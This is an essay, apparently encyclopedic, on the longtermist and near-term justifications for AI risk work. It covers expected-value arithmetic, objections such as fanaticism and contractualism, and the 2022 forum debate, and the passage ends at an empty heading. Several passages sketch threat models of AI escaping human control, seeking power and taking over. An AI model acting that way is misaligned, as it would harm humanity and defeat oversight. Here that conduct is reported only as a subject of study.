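# Longtermist and near-term catastrophe justifications for working on AI risk

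## The two reasons given for working on AI risk

Since the early 2000s, a growing number of philosophers, computer scientists and donors have worked to prevent disasters that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. In the worst cases they consider, AI systems more capable than people escape human control and then kill everyone or hold power over humanity permanently. They have given two main reasons for this work. The first is that human extinction would destroy an enormous future and prevent the lives of all the people who would have lived in it. The second is that an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today.

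The longtermist reason for working on AI risk is based on the size of the future. The near-term catastrophe argument is that AI risk deserves work because it could kill people alive today, whatever one thinks of future generations. A person can accept both. The dispute has mostly been about whether the near-term argument is enough on its own, and which argument to present first to people who have heard neither.

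### One takeover, two reasons

Suppose AI systems seize control of the world ten years from now and everybody dies. On the near-term catastrophe argument, those roughly eight billion deaths are the only reason needed to work on AI risk. Longtermists agree that the deaths would be terrible, but they also count everyone who would have been born over the following thousands or millions of years, who would far outnumber those killed. Both groups want to prevent the same takeover by the same date, and they might well fund the same laboratory to work on it.

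The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, observed that the typical pandemic project longtermist funds were paying for at the time aimed to prevent outbreaks in the next 10 to 30 years. Such a project might save a flourishing future, but it might also save "you and everyone you know", and Alexander thought most listeners would find this the better reason to care.

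The details of the takeover affect the two reasons differently. If it happened 200 years from now, it would kill nobody alive today, so the near-term argument would no longer apply, while the longtermist argument would be almost as strong. If AI systems killed nine people in ten and left the rest free to rebuild, the disaster would be nine-tenths as bad as extinction when measured in present lives. A longtermist would consider it much less bad than extinction, because most of the future could still happen. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022) that the distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation matters a lot to longtermists and rather less to him. AI systems might also do exactly what their makers tell them, and the makers might use them to fix bad values in place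 for ever. This need not kill anyone, so an argument about deaths gives little reason to worry about it, but a longtermist may think that most of the value of the future would be lost.

### What the terms mean

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations, including very distant ones, should be a key moral priority of our time. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017 (Steele 2022, *'Longtermism'*), and it caught on within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. EA also supplied much of the early money for AI safety. People who urge governments to take a long view of climate change usually mean decades, perhaps a century, while longtermists take seriously the idea that the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad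 2025, introduction to *Essays on Longtermism*).

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be the most important consideration in what we do now. The weaker view is only that they should be a priority, so somebody can accept it and still give most of their money to malaria prevention. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have defended the strong view in a paper that Thornley condenses in a *Summary*. They give it two forms, one about which actions have the most value and another about what people ought to do. When MacAskill replied to Alexander in 2022, though, he said that he preferred to promote the weaker view, because he was more confident that it was true and he thought that, as things stood, the strong view would recommend the same actions most of the time.

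An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of disaster that endangers billions of people, whether or not humanity could recover. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist organisations, treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic ones. Its *Glossary of Terms* includes two existential disasters short of extinction: an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent world takeover by a totalitarian regime.

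Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, pointed out in April 2022 that replacing the label "longtermism" with "existential risk" does not remove the far future, because the word "potential" in that definition still refers to it. This is a fair criticism of Alexander's title, but it weakens his argument less, since he wanted people to consider the prospect of their own deaths, and "extinction" or "catastrophe" would have worked as well.

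On a person-affecting moral view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often only those who exist now. On such a view, extinction does not wrong the people who would have been born later, because they never exist to suffer the loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) contrasts this with an impersonal perspective, on which all possible future generations matter too. He notes that individuals' chances of dying matter greatly in person-affecting thinking, whereas existential risk becomes a central concern in impersonal thinking.

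The near-term catastrophe argument does not require the person-affecting view. Anyone who thinks that eight billion deaths would be bad can make it, including a convinced longtermist. MacAskill, a longtermist, wrote that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

People usually support both reasons with expected value calculations, which multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Steele illustrates this with a choice between a 1% chance of helping a trillion people in the future and the certainty of helping a billion today. The gamble helps 10 billion people in expectation, ten times as many as the safe option, but many people would still refuse it.

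For work on AI risk the sum is short. If a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would destroy value V, the project is worth

Δp × V.

If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, a project that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A longtermist uses the same reduction in probability but also counts future people, so the value at stake is far larger. Both sides therefore need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how tractable the problem is, meaning how much a given amount of money or work reduces it. They disagree about how much is at stake, but this disagreement affects the decision only when the other factors leave the choice close.

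The near-term argument also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The argument requires it to arrive within the lifetimes of people now living, so it would fail if the forecast were centuries. The longtermist argument depends less on the forecast, though an early date makes the work more urgent for longtermists too.

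### What "near-term" covers

In this debate, a near-term catastrophe means mass death within the next few decades, not harms that AI systems already cause, such as a biased algorithm rejecting job applicants because of their race. People who care most about present harms often distrust both reasons. For example, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attention to existential risk distracts from harm that anyone can observe today, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Predicting a catastrophe in the 2030s instead of the year 30,000 would answer at most part of that complaint, since it would still be a forecast.

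Funders have used "near-termist" in another sense. Until 2021, Open Philanthropy applied it to the half of its work that aimed at verifiable results within our lifetimes, including global health and farm animal welfare. It then renamed that half "Global Health and Wellbeing". A near-termist donor in the older sense paid for things like vaccines, and may well have thought AI risk a waste of money. Older forum posts are hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes these donors from researchers who fear that AI will kill them before they turn sixty.

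### Sound, sincere or persuasive

People who argue about which reason to give first tend to conflate three questions: whether a reason is sound, whether it motivates the people doing the work, and whether it persuades anyone else.

Whether a reason is sound depends on ethical questions, such as whether it is bad if people never come to exist, and on estimates of how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can make it less likely. The number of people who find the reason appealing is irrelevant. The journalist Matthew Yglesias was making a claim about soundness when he wrote in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that trying to curb existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

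People's motives for working on AI risk can differ from the two reasons given for it. Nanda was working full time on AI safety while highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. He had some sympathy for person-affecting views and did not really think of himself as a longtermist. He thought the chance of extinction within his own lifetime was reason enough to do the work. But he admitted that his day-to-day motivation came more easily from intellectual satisfaction and from spending time among people who thought highly of the work than from either of the two reasons.

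Persuasion is a matter of framing, the choice of which reason, label or aspect of a subject to present to an audience. Researchers can test framing by showing different messages to different people, but they can't test the moral worth of people not yet born. Much of the 2022 dispute was about framing. Alexander said that philosophers whose real motive was longtermist should say so, and his advice was about how to talk to everyone else. Nanda was writing about introductory pitches and courses, and was content for the moral philosophy to come up later. MacAskill answered that the best message varies with the person and the setting, and that it is easy to guess wrong without evidence.

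The questions do bear on one another, which is probably why people confuse them. MacAskill was nervous about any plan to promote something different from, or weaker than, what its promoters fundamentally believe, so for him the choice of message depended on the motive. A movement that recruits with one reason will also probably end up with members who hold that reason and have never thought much about the other. Still, an answer to one question is a poor guide to the next. If a survey found that talk of grandchildren moved voters more than talk of their own deaths, that would not change the moral standing of future generations.

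### Who took part, and when

Philosophers such as Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill made most of the arguments about whether the two reasons are sound. MacAskill also had a stake in the framing, because he had a book to sell and a movement to represent. Among AI researchers, Nanda spoke for those who had never needed the philosophy. Grantmakers had to decide what to call their budgets. The main one, Open Philanthropy, was giving more than $750 million a year across all causes (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Recruiters, who ran introductory courses, student groups and careers advice, wanted an opening that would put off as few listeners as possible.

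Outside critics were less interested in which of the two reasons people gave. Steele lists their charges that longtermists rely on impossible predictions, get carried away with robot apocalypses and asteroid strikes, hold mistaken moral views and neglect present needs. The charge about robot apocalypses applies to both reasons, but the one about moral views mostly doesn't apply to the near-term catastrophe argument, which requires only the premise that it is bad when people die.

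In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays to technology could be worth it if they lowered existential risk. MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017. By early 2022 the long-term future featured in the branding of the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book, *What We Owe the Future*. Nanda published his post on 11 February 2022 and Alexander followed on 6 April. The forum debate continued into August, when MacAskill's book came out. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had set up the Future Fund, collapsed that November. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". The fund behind Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* report (2023) later became the Emerging Challenges Fund. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy named its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", which it explained in an *AI Program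 Update* (2025), and on 18 November the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. In 2026 Bostrom returned to the timing of advanced AI, now from the standpoint of people already alive, and concluded that for them even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

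## The argument from the size of the future

Early versions of the longtermist argument concerned nuclear weapons. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make Earth uninhabitable for people. The next year the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that firestorms would darken the upper atmosphere for years and cause a global famine. According to The New York Review of Books, both made a philosophical point as well as a scientific one, that the new weapons put more at risk than the people then alive.

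In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would prevent any future generations from living in that time.

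The argument assumes that after a smaller disaster, the survivors' descendants would fill the world again. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a *Summary thread* on *Essays on Longtermism*, explain that if a disaster kills 10% of people and the population never recovers, it also removes 10% of all future lives, so it does as much long-run damage per death as extinction. Extinction does more damage per death only if the population would at least partly recover from the smaller disaster. Of the three models of fertility they examined, only one clearly predicts recovery after a plague that leaves buildings and machines standing. None predicts recovery after a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportions.

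### The premises

The argument starts from an estimate of how many people could still live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Computers built around the stars could run far more minds, which would raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second. Even so, Bostrom put safety before speed, and he reduced a utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

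Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives a version of the argument that leaves out space travel and digital minds. It supposes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ people (ten thousand trillion) could still be born.

The moral premise is that those lives count as much as ours. Bostrom assumes that lives are usually worth living, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value depends neither on when it happens nor on whether the person already exists. People with person-affecting views reject the assumption about existence. The assumption about timing matters just as much to the calculation. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) admit that even a modest discount for time alone would defeat the argument. At 1% a year,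 a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. They report that almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided, and 38% of specialists surveyed on the question agreed that the rate should be zero.

The argument also depends on people alive now being able to predictably affect the far future. The effects of many actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, and look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve twice. They think survival is persistent too. Changing the chance that the world enters one state rather than the other therefore changes how the far future is likely to go.

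From these premises they conclude that the best donations and career choices are close to the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the next century or so. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices, not everyday ones such as where to shop.

### One hundred million lives or eighty

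Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. Bostrom's cautious figure for the future then gives

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 100 million lives saved in expectation,

while counting only the eight billion people now alive gives

10⁻⁸ × 8 × 10⁹ = 80.

Whether saving 80 lives is a good result depends on what the project costs. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. At that rate, a donor who counts only people alive today should pay up to $320,000 for the project, while one who also counts everyone who might be born should pay up to $400 billion.

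The same comparison can also be made for different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That money would save 250,000 people if spent on bednets. If only living people count, AI work saves more lives in expectation when the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is above roughly 0.3%. If 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the chance only has to be above one in 400 million.

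According to the argument, even someone who thinks fears about AI are wildly overblown, and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, should work on the risk. Defenders count this as the argument's main advantage. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the size of the stakes was perhaps the strongest reason for treating existential risk as significant, and he acknowledged how subjective the probability estimates were.

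People who put the chance at 5% or 10%, though, are already far above 0.3% and, if they accept the other numbers, can justify the work without counting future generations. This advantage therefore matters mainly to people who think the catastrophe very unlikely or the work very ineffective, and a calculation like this is hardest to trust in those cases.

### Why AI became the leading example

In 2013 Bostrom listed machine intelligence alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as a possible source of existential risk. By 2020 AI had become the leading concern. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI that escapes human control, his highest estimate for any single risk.

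A high probability helps, but Greaves and MacAskill's calculations show that AI could lead the list without one. They used three figures for the expected number of future people: 10²⁴, which they think any reasonable estimate must reach, and 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for sceptics. Thornley explains that a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives a century, is enough to produce the smallest figure. The table gives the expected number of lives, or their equivalent in value, that $100 would save.

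| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Spending on AI risk is the only option in the table that is more cost-effective than bednets in every column. For AI, they assumed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they found typical of expert judgment. If $1 billion of spending prevents 1% of such catastrophes, it lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.

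AI ranks first in the table, but its estimates have the weakest support. NASA's asteroid survey had a known cost and a countable result, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that nobody has hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They say that for the AI case to fail, one would have to assume an expected future of only 10¹⁴ people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious. A reader could accept every moral premise and still doubt the AI estimate, perhaps because safety research might achieve nothing or might speed up development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Greaves and MacAskill's case also relied on such work being neglected, since the only major foundation in the field was then spending under $30 million a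 year on AI. They weren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects.

Longtermists have another reason to focus on AI, apart from cost. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born will not be moved by 10¹⁶ missing lives, but an AI takeover need not leave the universe empty. In Bostrom's classic account, the AI settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, and a dictator with an AI police force might want a vast population of followers. Greaves and MacAskill think that digital workers could be conscious too. In these cases a huge population exists whatever anyone does, and work on AI affects how well it lives, which matters on most views in population ethics. Some strict person-affecting views are exceptions, because they rule out comparing futures that contain different people. The argument also doesn't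 apply to a takeover that leaves nothing conscious behind, since that case is equivalent to extinction.

### A danger that returns every century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts that a world with more happy people is better but disputes the arithmetic, mainly the figure of 100 million lives.

The risk of extinction recurs every century, but Bostrom counts it only once in his calculation and then assumes humanity lasts a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. The seemingly small reduction in Bostrom's calculation would therefore require people to make the world roughly 100,000 times safer and keep it that way.

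A project that lowers the risk only in this century achieves much less. If humanity survives the century and then faces a constant risk *r* in each later one, it can expect to complete

(1 − *r*) / *r*

further centuries on average. At 20% that is four. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, those four centuries contain 4 billion people, and the one in 100 million cut saves 40 of them in expectation, half as many as it saves among the living. Ten billion lives per century would make it 400. At a risk of 1% per century the two answers become about 1,000 and 10,000, which is still nowhere near 100 million.

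Thorstad applied the same kind of model to published cost-effectiveness estimates for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One estimate was $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Assuming a background risk of 20% raised this to between $7,100 and $20,000, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowered biological risk for only one century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. This is awkward for longtermists, because the more dangerous they think the world is and will remain, the less value they should see in removing any one danger.

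Their usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Ord defends this view, and Thorstad mostly sets it aside in this paper. AI fits the view better than most dangers do, because much of the fear concerns a single transition, and people who survived it in control of very capable AI systems might use them to guard against every other danger. This reasoning is speculative. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that spreading into space would give limited protection from hostile AI or engineered diseases, and that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us most today.

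But a longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the danger will pass. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the risk falls far enough for all 10¹⁶ people to be born, the project saves 100,000 lives in expectation, which is far fewer than 100 million but still far more than 80.

Thorstad's objection is therefore compatible with the argument's ethical premises. It lowers the value of preventing extinction from any cause, including AI, by an amount that depends on a forecast. He models only extinction, so his calculations don't cover a lasting dictatorship enforced by AI.

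### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Relying on one chance in 1,000 to rescue the argument has a drawback, and Tarsney estimated how large it might be. He compared two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. For existential risk, he used a deliberately conservative estimate. He assumed that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on reducing the risk, it would raise its chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. The $1 million's proportional share of that increase is about two in 100 trillion.

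The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it, such as a fresh catastrophe or another intelligent species taking our place. If such events happen at a yearly rate *r*, and humanity stays on Earth, the project is worth roughly

*p* × *v* / *r*,

where *p* is the change in the chance of survival and *v* is the value of each year of civilisation. On these figures the project beats public health only if *r* is below about one in 80 million per year, which is extremely demanding. If people eventually settle other stars, the threshold relaxes to about one in 7,400.

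Nobody knows which of these futures to expect, and the uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney gave space settlement a probability of only one in 1,000 and, if it happens, gave the same probability to a cancelling rate of one in a million or lower. The existential risk project still came out about 47 times as valuable as public health. An altruist who simply maximises expected value should be a longtermist. But nearly all the value may then depend on a chain of unlikely events with a joint probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁸, and Tarsney thinks it reasonable to worry about an argument that relies on such small probabilities.

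Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean following expected value even when it favors a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain, smaller one. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone else. Greaves and MacAskill count the reliance on fanaticism among the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

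One reply is that the alternatives are also bad. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Someone who accepts the first gamble but refuses the last must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds. That looks irrational too, though probably fewer people will find it intuitively wrong.

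The other reply is that the probabilities are not that small. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets against risks of around one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion spent on AI would avert catastrophe with a probability of at least one in 100,000. This reply works better for governments than for individuals. By the same arithmetic, a $10,000 donation has one chance in ten billion of averting catastrophe, and they admit that few everyday decisions rely on odds that low.

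The fanaticism objection challenges a philosophical premise of the argument, the rule that values should be multiplied by probabilities even when the probabilities are tiny. How much the objection matters for AI depends on how large the probabilities actually are. If a government could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by a whole percentage point, nobody would call it fanatical to try. The objection is strongest for readers who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and they are the readers the longtermist calculation was meant to persuade.

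### What we owe to each person

The last objection would stand even if every number were right. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues from contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and different people's complaints cannot be added together. A hundred headaches never outweigh one death, because each headache is compared with the death separately.

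Curran describes a case in which 100 million people each face a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and one man, Arthur, already has it. There is money for either a cheap pill that would protect the whole group or an expensive treatment that would almost certainly cure Arthur. The pill would save 5,000 people in expectation. The contractualist still treats Arthur, because his complaint of near-certain death is stronger than any other individual's complaint of a tiny risk.

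Curran rejects the suggestion that it would be fairer to speak for the 5,000 who will die, whoever they turn out to be. AI either goes rogue or it doesn't, so there is no outcome in which a predictable 5,000 people die. Every potential victim has a complaint of death, but it is heavily discounted because the project barely changes the odds.

Curran assumes that future people have complaints of the same kind as ours, but argues that theirs are weaker because we can do so little for each of them. This argument is easy to mistake for the view that we owe more to actual people than to possible ones, but that view contradicts Curran's assumption.

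Many readers will think that this discredits contractualism instead, a worry Curran takes seriously. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million, and making the city safe would leave one distant patient untreated. Surely a government may protect the city. Curran replies that a long programme of disaster prevention can be expected to save somebody eventually, because disasters happen and measures such as earthquake-resistant building are known to work. Efforts to improve the far future, she thinks, have low odds of success because we lack the power to control it, and waiting longer doesn't improve those odds. She admits that the reply is incomplete, since even if a programme had a 70% chance of saving lives, each person it might save would have a weaker complaint than a patient facing certain death.

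Greaves and MacAskill answer that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is modest and no serious rights stand in the way, people ought to choose an option close to the best. They argue that a ban on adding up small benefits would go too far, because it would also excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War or a citizen from voting, where the benefit to any one other person is tiny. But they concede in a footnote that nobody in these examples gives up the chance to save many identified people, whereas a donor who funds AI safety instead of work on malaria does.

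Curran's objection is to the philosophical step from what would be best to what we ought to do. It applies to living people as well as future ones. If a project would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, each living person would have only a very weak complaint if we didn't pursue it, and a contractualist would still treat Arthur first. Living people would have strong complaints only if the danger to each of them were large and someone could greatly reduce it.

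## The argument from the lives of people alive today

Greaves and MacAskill designed their calculation to persuade even people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. By 2022, many people working on AI risk thought a catastrophe was fairly likely and expected that, if it came, it would come within their lifetimes. Several writers pointed out that anyone who believed this didn't need to count future generations to justify working on AI risk.

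Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was a forerunner. His 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century* argued that AI could transform the world within decades. It also discussed how vast the future might be, but much of the series was about what AI could do and when. Nanda credited the series as a partial inspiration for his own post.

### Nanda's one per cent

In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Nanda argued that most of what effective altruists wanted newcomers to do followed from either the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime or the claim that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance.

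Nanda supported the AI claim by arguing that engineers may well be able to surpass human intelligence, since evolution produced it despite severe limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head. People would then share the world with something more intelligent than themselves, as gorillas do now, and gorillas survive mainly because people want them to. He added that AI systems often find unexpected ways to meet their objectives, and that the right objective is notoriously hard to specify. A highly capable system that made plans and understood how power works might have an incentive to compete with humanity for control. He put the chance of extinction at 10–20% but argued only for 1%, because he wanted listeners to have to accept as little as possible.

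Set out in full, the near-term catastrophe argument has five premises:

1. AI systems more capable than people may well arrive while most people now alive are still living. (Empirical)
2. If they arrive, there is a substantial chance that they will kill everyone, or nearly everyone. (Empirical)
3. Work done now can lower that chance by a worthwhile amount. (Empirical)
4. The deaths of billions of people would be terrible. (Moral)
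5. It is worth a lot of effort to prevent a terrible outcome that has a substantial chance of happening, even though it may never happen anyway. (Moral)

Therefore work on AI risk deserves a lot of effort, whatever one thinks of future generations.

Almost nobody denies the fourth premise. Nanda noted that the fifth is weaker than a rule of maximising expected value, since people with no theory of probability still expect bridges and planes to have a failure rate far below one in a thousand. The worry about fanaticism therefore hardly arises when the probability is 1%.

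Nanda argued at some length for the first two empirical premises, but said little about the third except that he thought the risk was tractable. A reader could agree that AI might kill everyone and still doubt that another safety researcher would help.

Nanda allowed that someone could accept this conclusion and still think climate change, global poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem, though he did not think so himself. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied to arguments of this kind that AI risk is the top priority only if people take future generations into account.

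### Arguing about the right thing

Alexander preferred this argument partly because of the objections it invites. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* he complained that effective altruists often began with the moral value of people in the year 30,000. Listeners then objected that nobody can know how our actions will affect a time so far away, which Alexander thought a side issue. He wanted listeners to ask whether there really is a high chance that we will all die soon. He also thought that people who talked about existential risk instead would be less open to the charge that they lack empathy for those suffering now.

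A pseudonymous AI safety researcher made a similar complaint that July. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) described introductory courses getting stuck on total utilitarianism and on whether to rely on expected value when probabilities are tiny. Even if the teacher won those arguments, the students still had to be persuaded about AI, so the philosophy only added a step.

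In Slow Boring, Yglesias compared AI risk to a new malaria parasite, discovered by someone checking on a bednet programme, that will very probably wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. That person should try to convince everyone that the parasite is real, but needn't convert them to the outlook behind the programme. Likewise, he argued, the dispute about AI is over a contentious empirical claim, and the further conclusion that "we should try to stop it" is uncontroversial. The claim would matter just as much to someone who cared only about their own family, or only about fish.

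The analogy makes the task look easier than it is. Biologists could examine a parasite and show their results to other biologists, whereas the AI systems in question did not exist in 2022. But Yglesias is right that a theory about future generations won't persuade someone who doubts the forecast.

Alexander also thought that longtermism rarely changes what anyone does. As a case where it would, he compared lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain with a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the present is indifferent between them, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and Alexander admitted that he included this option to make the two sides disagree. In practice, he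 thought, a $30 million project would reduce existential risk so much that both sides would support it.

He did find exceptions. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year, because the gain compounds over centuries, or to improve a civilisation's values very gradually. In his experience, longtermists seldom funded such projects, because they expected AI to end or transform civilisation within 100 years. The agreement he described therefore depended on that forecast. If longtermists had expected advanced AI in the year 2500, they would probably have spent their money very differently from people who cared only about people alive today.

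### The odds of dying young

In the July post, a 23-year-old man in the UK tried to make the danger feel personal. He wanted to know how likely AI was to kill him within 30 years, compared with other causes of death.

He took the chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2052 from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe came from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Together they gave roughly

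47% × 7.9% ≈ 3.7%.

British mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from other causes over the same period. If he did die young, then, the probability that AI would be the cause was

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%.

He estimated that no single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, or about 1.3 of those 5.3 percentage points, so AI was his most likely cause of death. He also thought the 7.9% was too low. With his own estimate of 25% and the same date for AI, his chance of dying from it would be about 12%, more than double his chance of dying from all other causes combined.

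A commenter called nostalgebraist found that the spreadsheet counted some deaths from AI in years when the author might already have died of something else, though correcting this error lowered the result only a little. Nostalgebraist's more serious objection was that dying young is unlikely even on these figures, and that anyone who does die young is more likely to have died in one of the ways that young people die. A similar calculation would rank buses above Alzheimer's disease, and that is no reason to care more about buses. The author answered that a young person killed by a bus loses perhaps 60 good years, while a person who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. He agreed that the statistic wasn't the logical basis of his argument, and said he had used it because it was vivid.

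Another problem with the 7.9% is that Carlsmith was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes AI systems taking power permanently but leaving people alive, so the chance of death should be lower. The author also warned that his figures were probably biased upward, because nearly everyone who had studied these questions in detail was already inclined to worry about them.

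He also denied that his argument was selfish. He compared AI safety to climate change, where one person's effort barely affects that person's own prospects.

### Why the argument needs high odds and an early date

One person who replied to Alexander showed students in an introductory course how much the probability matters. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 100 years is equivalent to about 7 million deaths a year, which the teacher put at 17 times the toll of malaria. A 1% chance is equivalent to 700,000 deaths a year, which is still comparable with malaria, and far fewer people work on AI risk. A 0.1% chance is equivalent to 70,000, and the teacher would spend more on dangers that are more likely.

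A longtermist's priorities hardly change over that range. Another reply argued that without the long-term future, the case depends on the chance really being 1% or more, and its writer considered most arguments for such a figure brittle. The writer's own estimate came from a feeling developed over years of work on the subject, which is hard to pass on in a few paragraphs. Making the near-term argument avoids a dispute about ethics, but its main weakness is that it relies on a number that even people who believe it struggle to justify to others.

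The date of transformative AI matters because people alive today may die of other causes first. Alexander quoted Cotra's report as giving a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and he addressed his warning to readers under about 50. Somebody who was 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052. A distant date also weakens the third premise. Nanda thought it much harder to reduce the danger from a kind of AI that nobody had yet invented than from systems like those already in use.

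Some of Alexander's readers doubted that the near-term argument was more persuasive. One, who often talked to people new to effective altruism, found that they took the basic ideas of longtermism seriously far more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally. Another said it was hard to tell a stranger at a party that transformative AI was 10 or 30 years away and might well kill over 100 million people "without sounding a little nuts". The longtermist argument at least didn't require the speaker to give a date.

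Other people reported the opposite. One reader had met many university students and organisers who had serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy but none about trying to prevent billions of deaths this century. These impressions come from conversations with people who had already shown an interest in effective altruism, so they are weak evidence about the wider public. The reader who found longtermism easier to persuade people of added that first reactions often reverse, because longtermism leads to strange conclusions when people think it through, while AI risk becomes more frightening when they learn what experts believe. That reader advised being open about both views from the start.

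All these exchanges took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when most people had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

### How the forecasts moved

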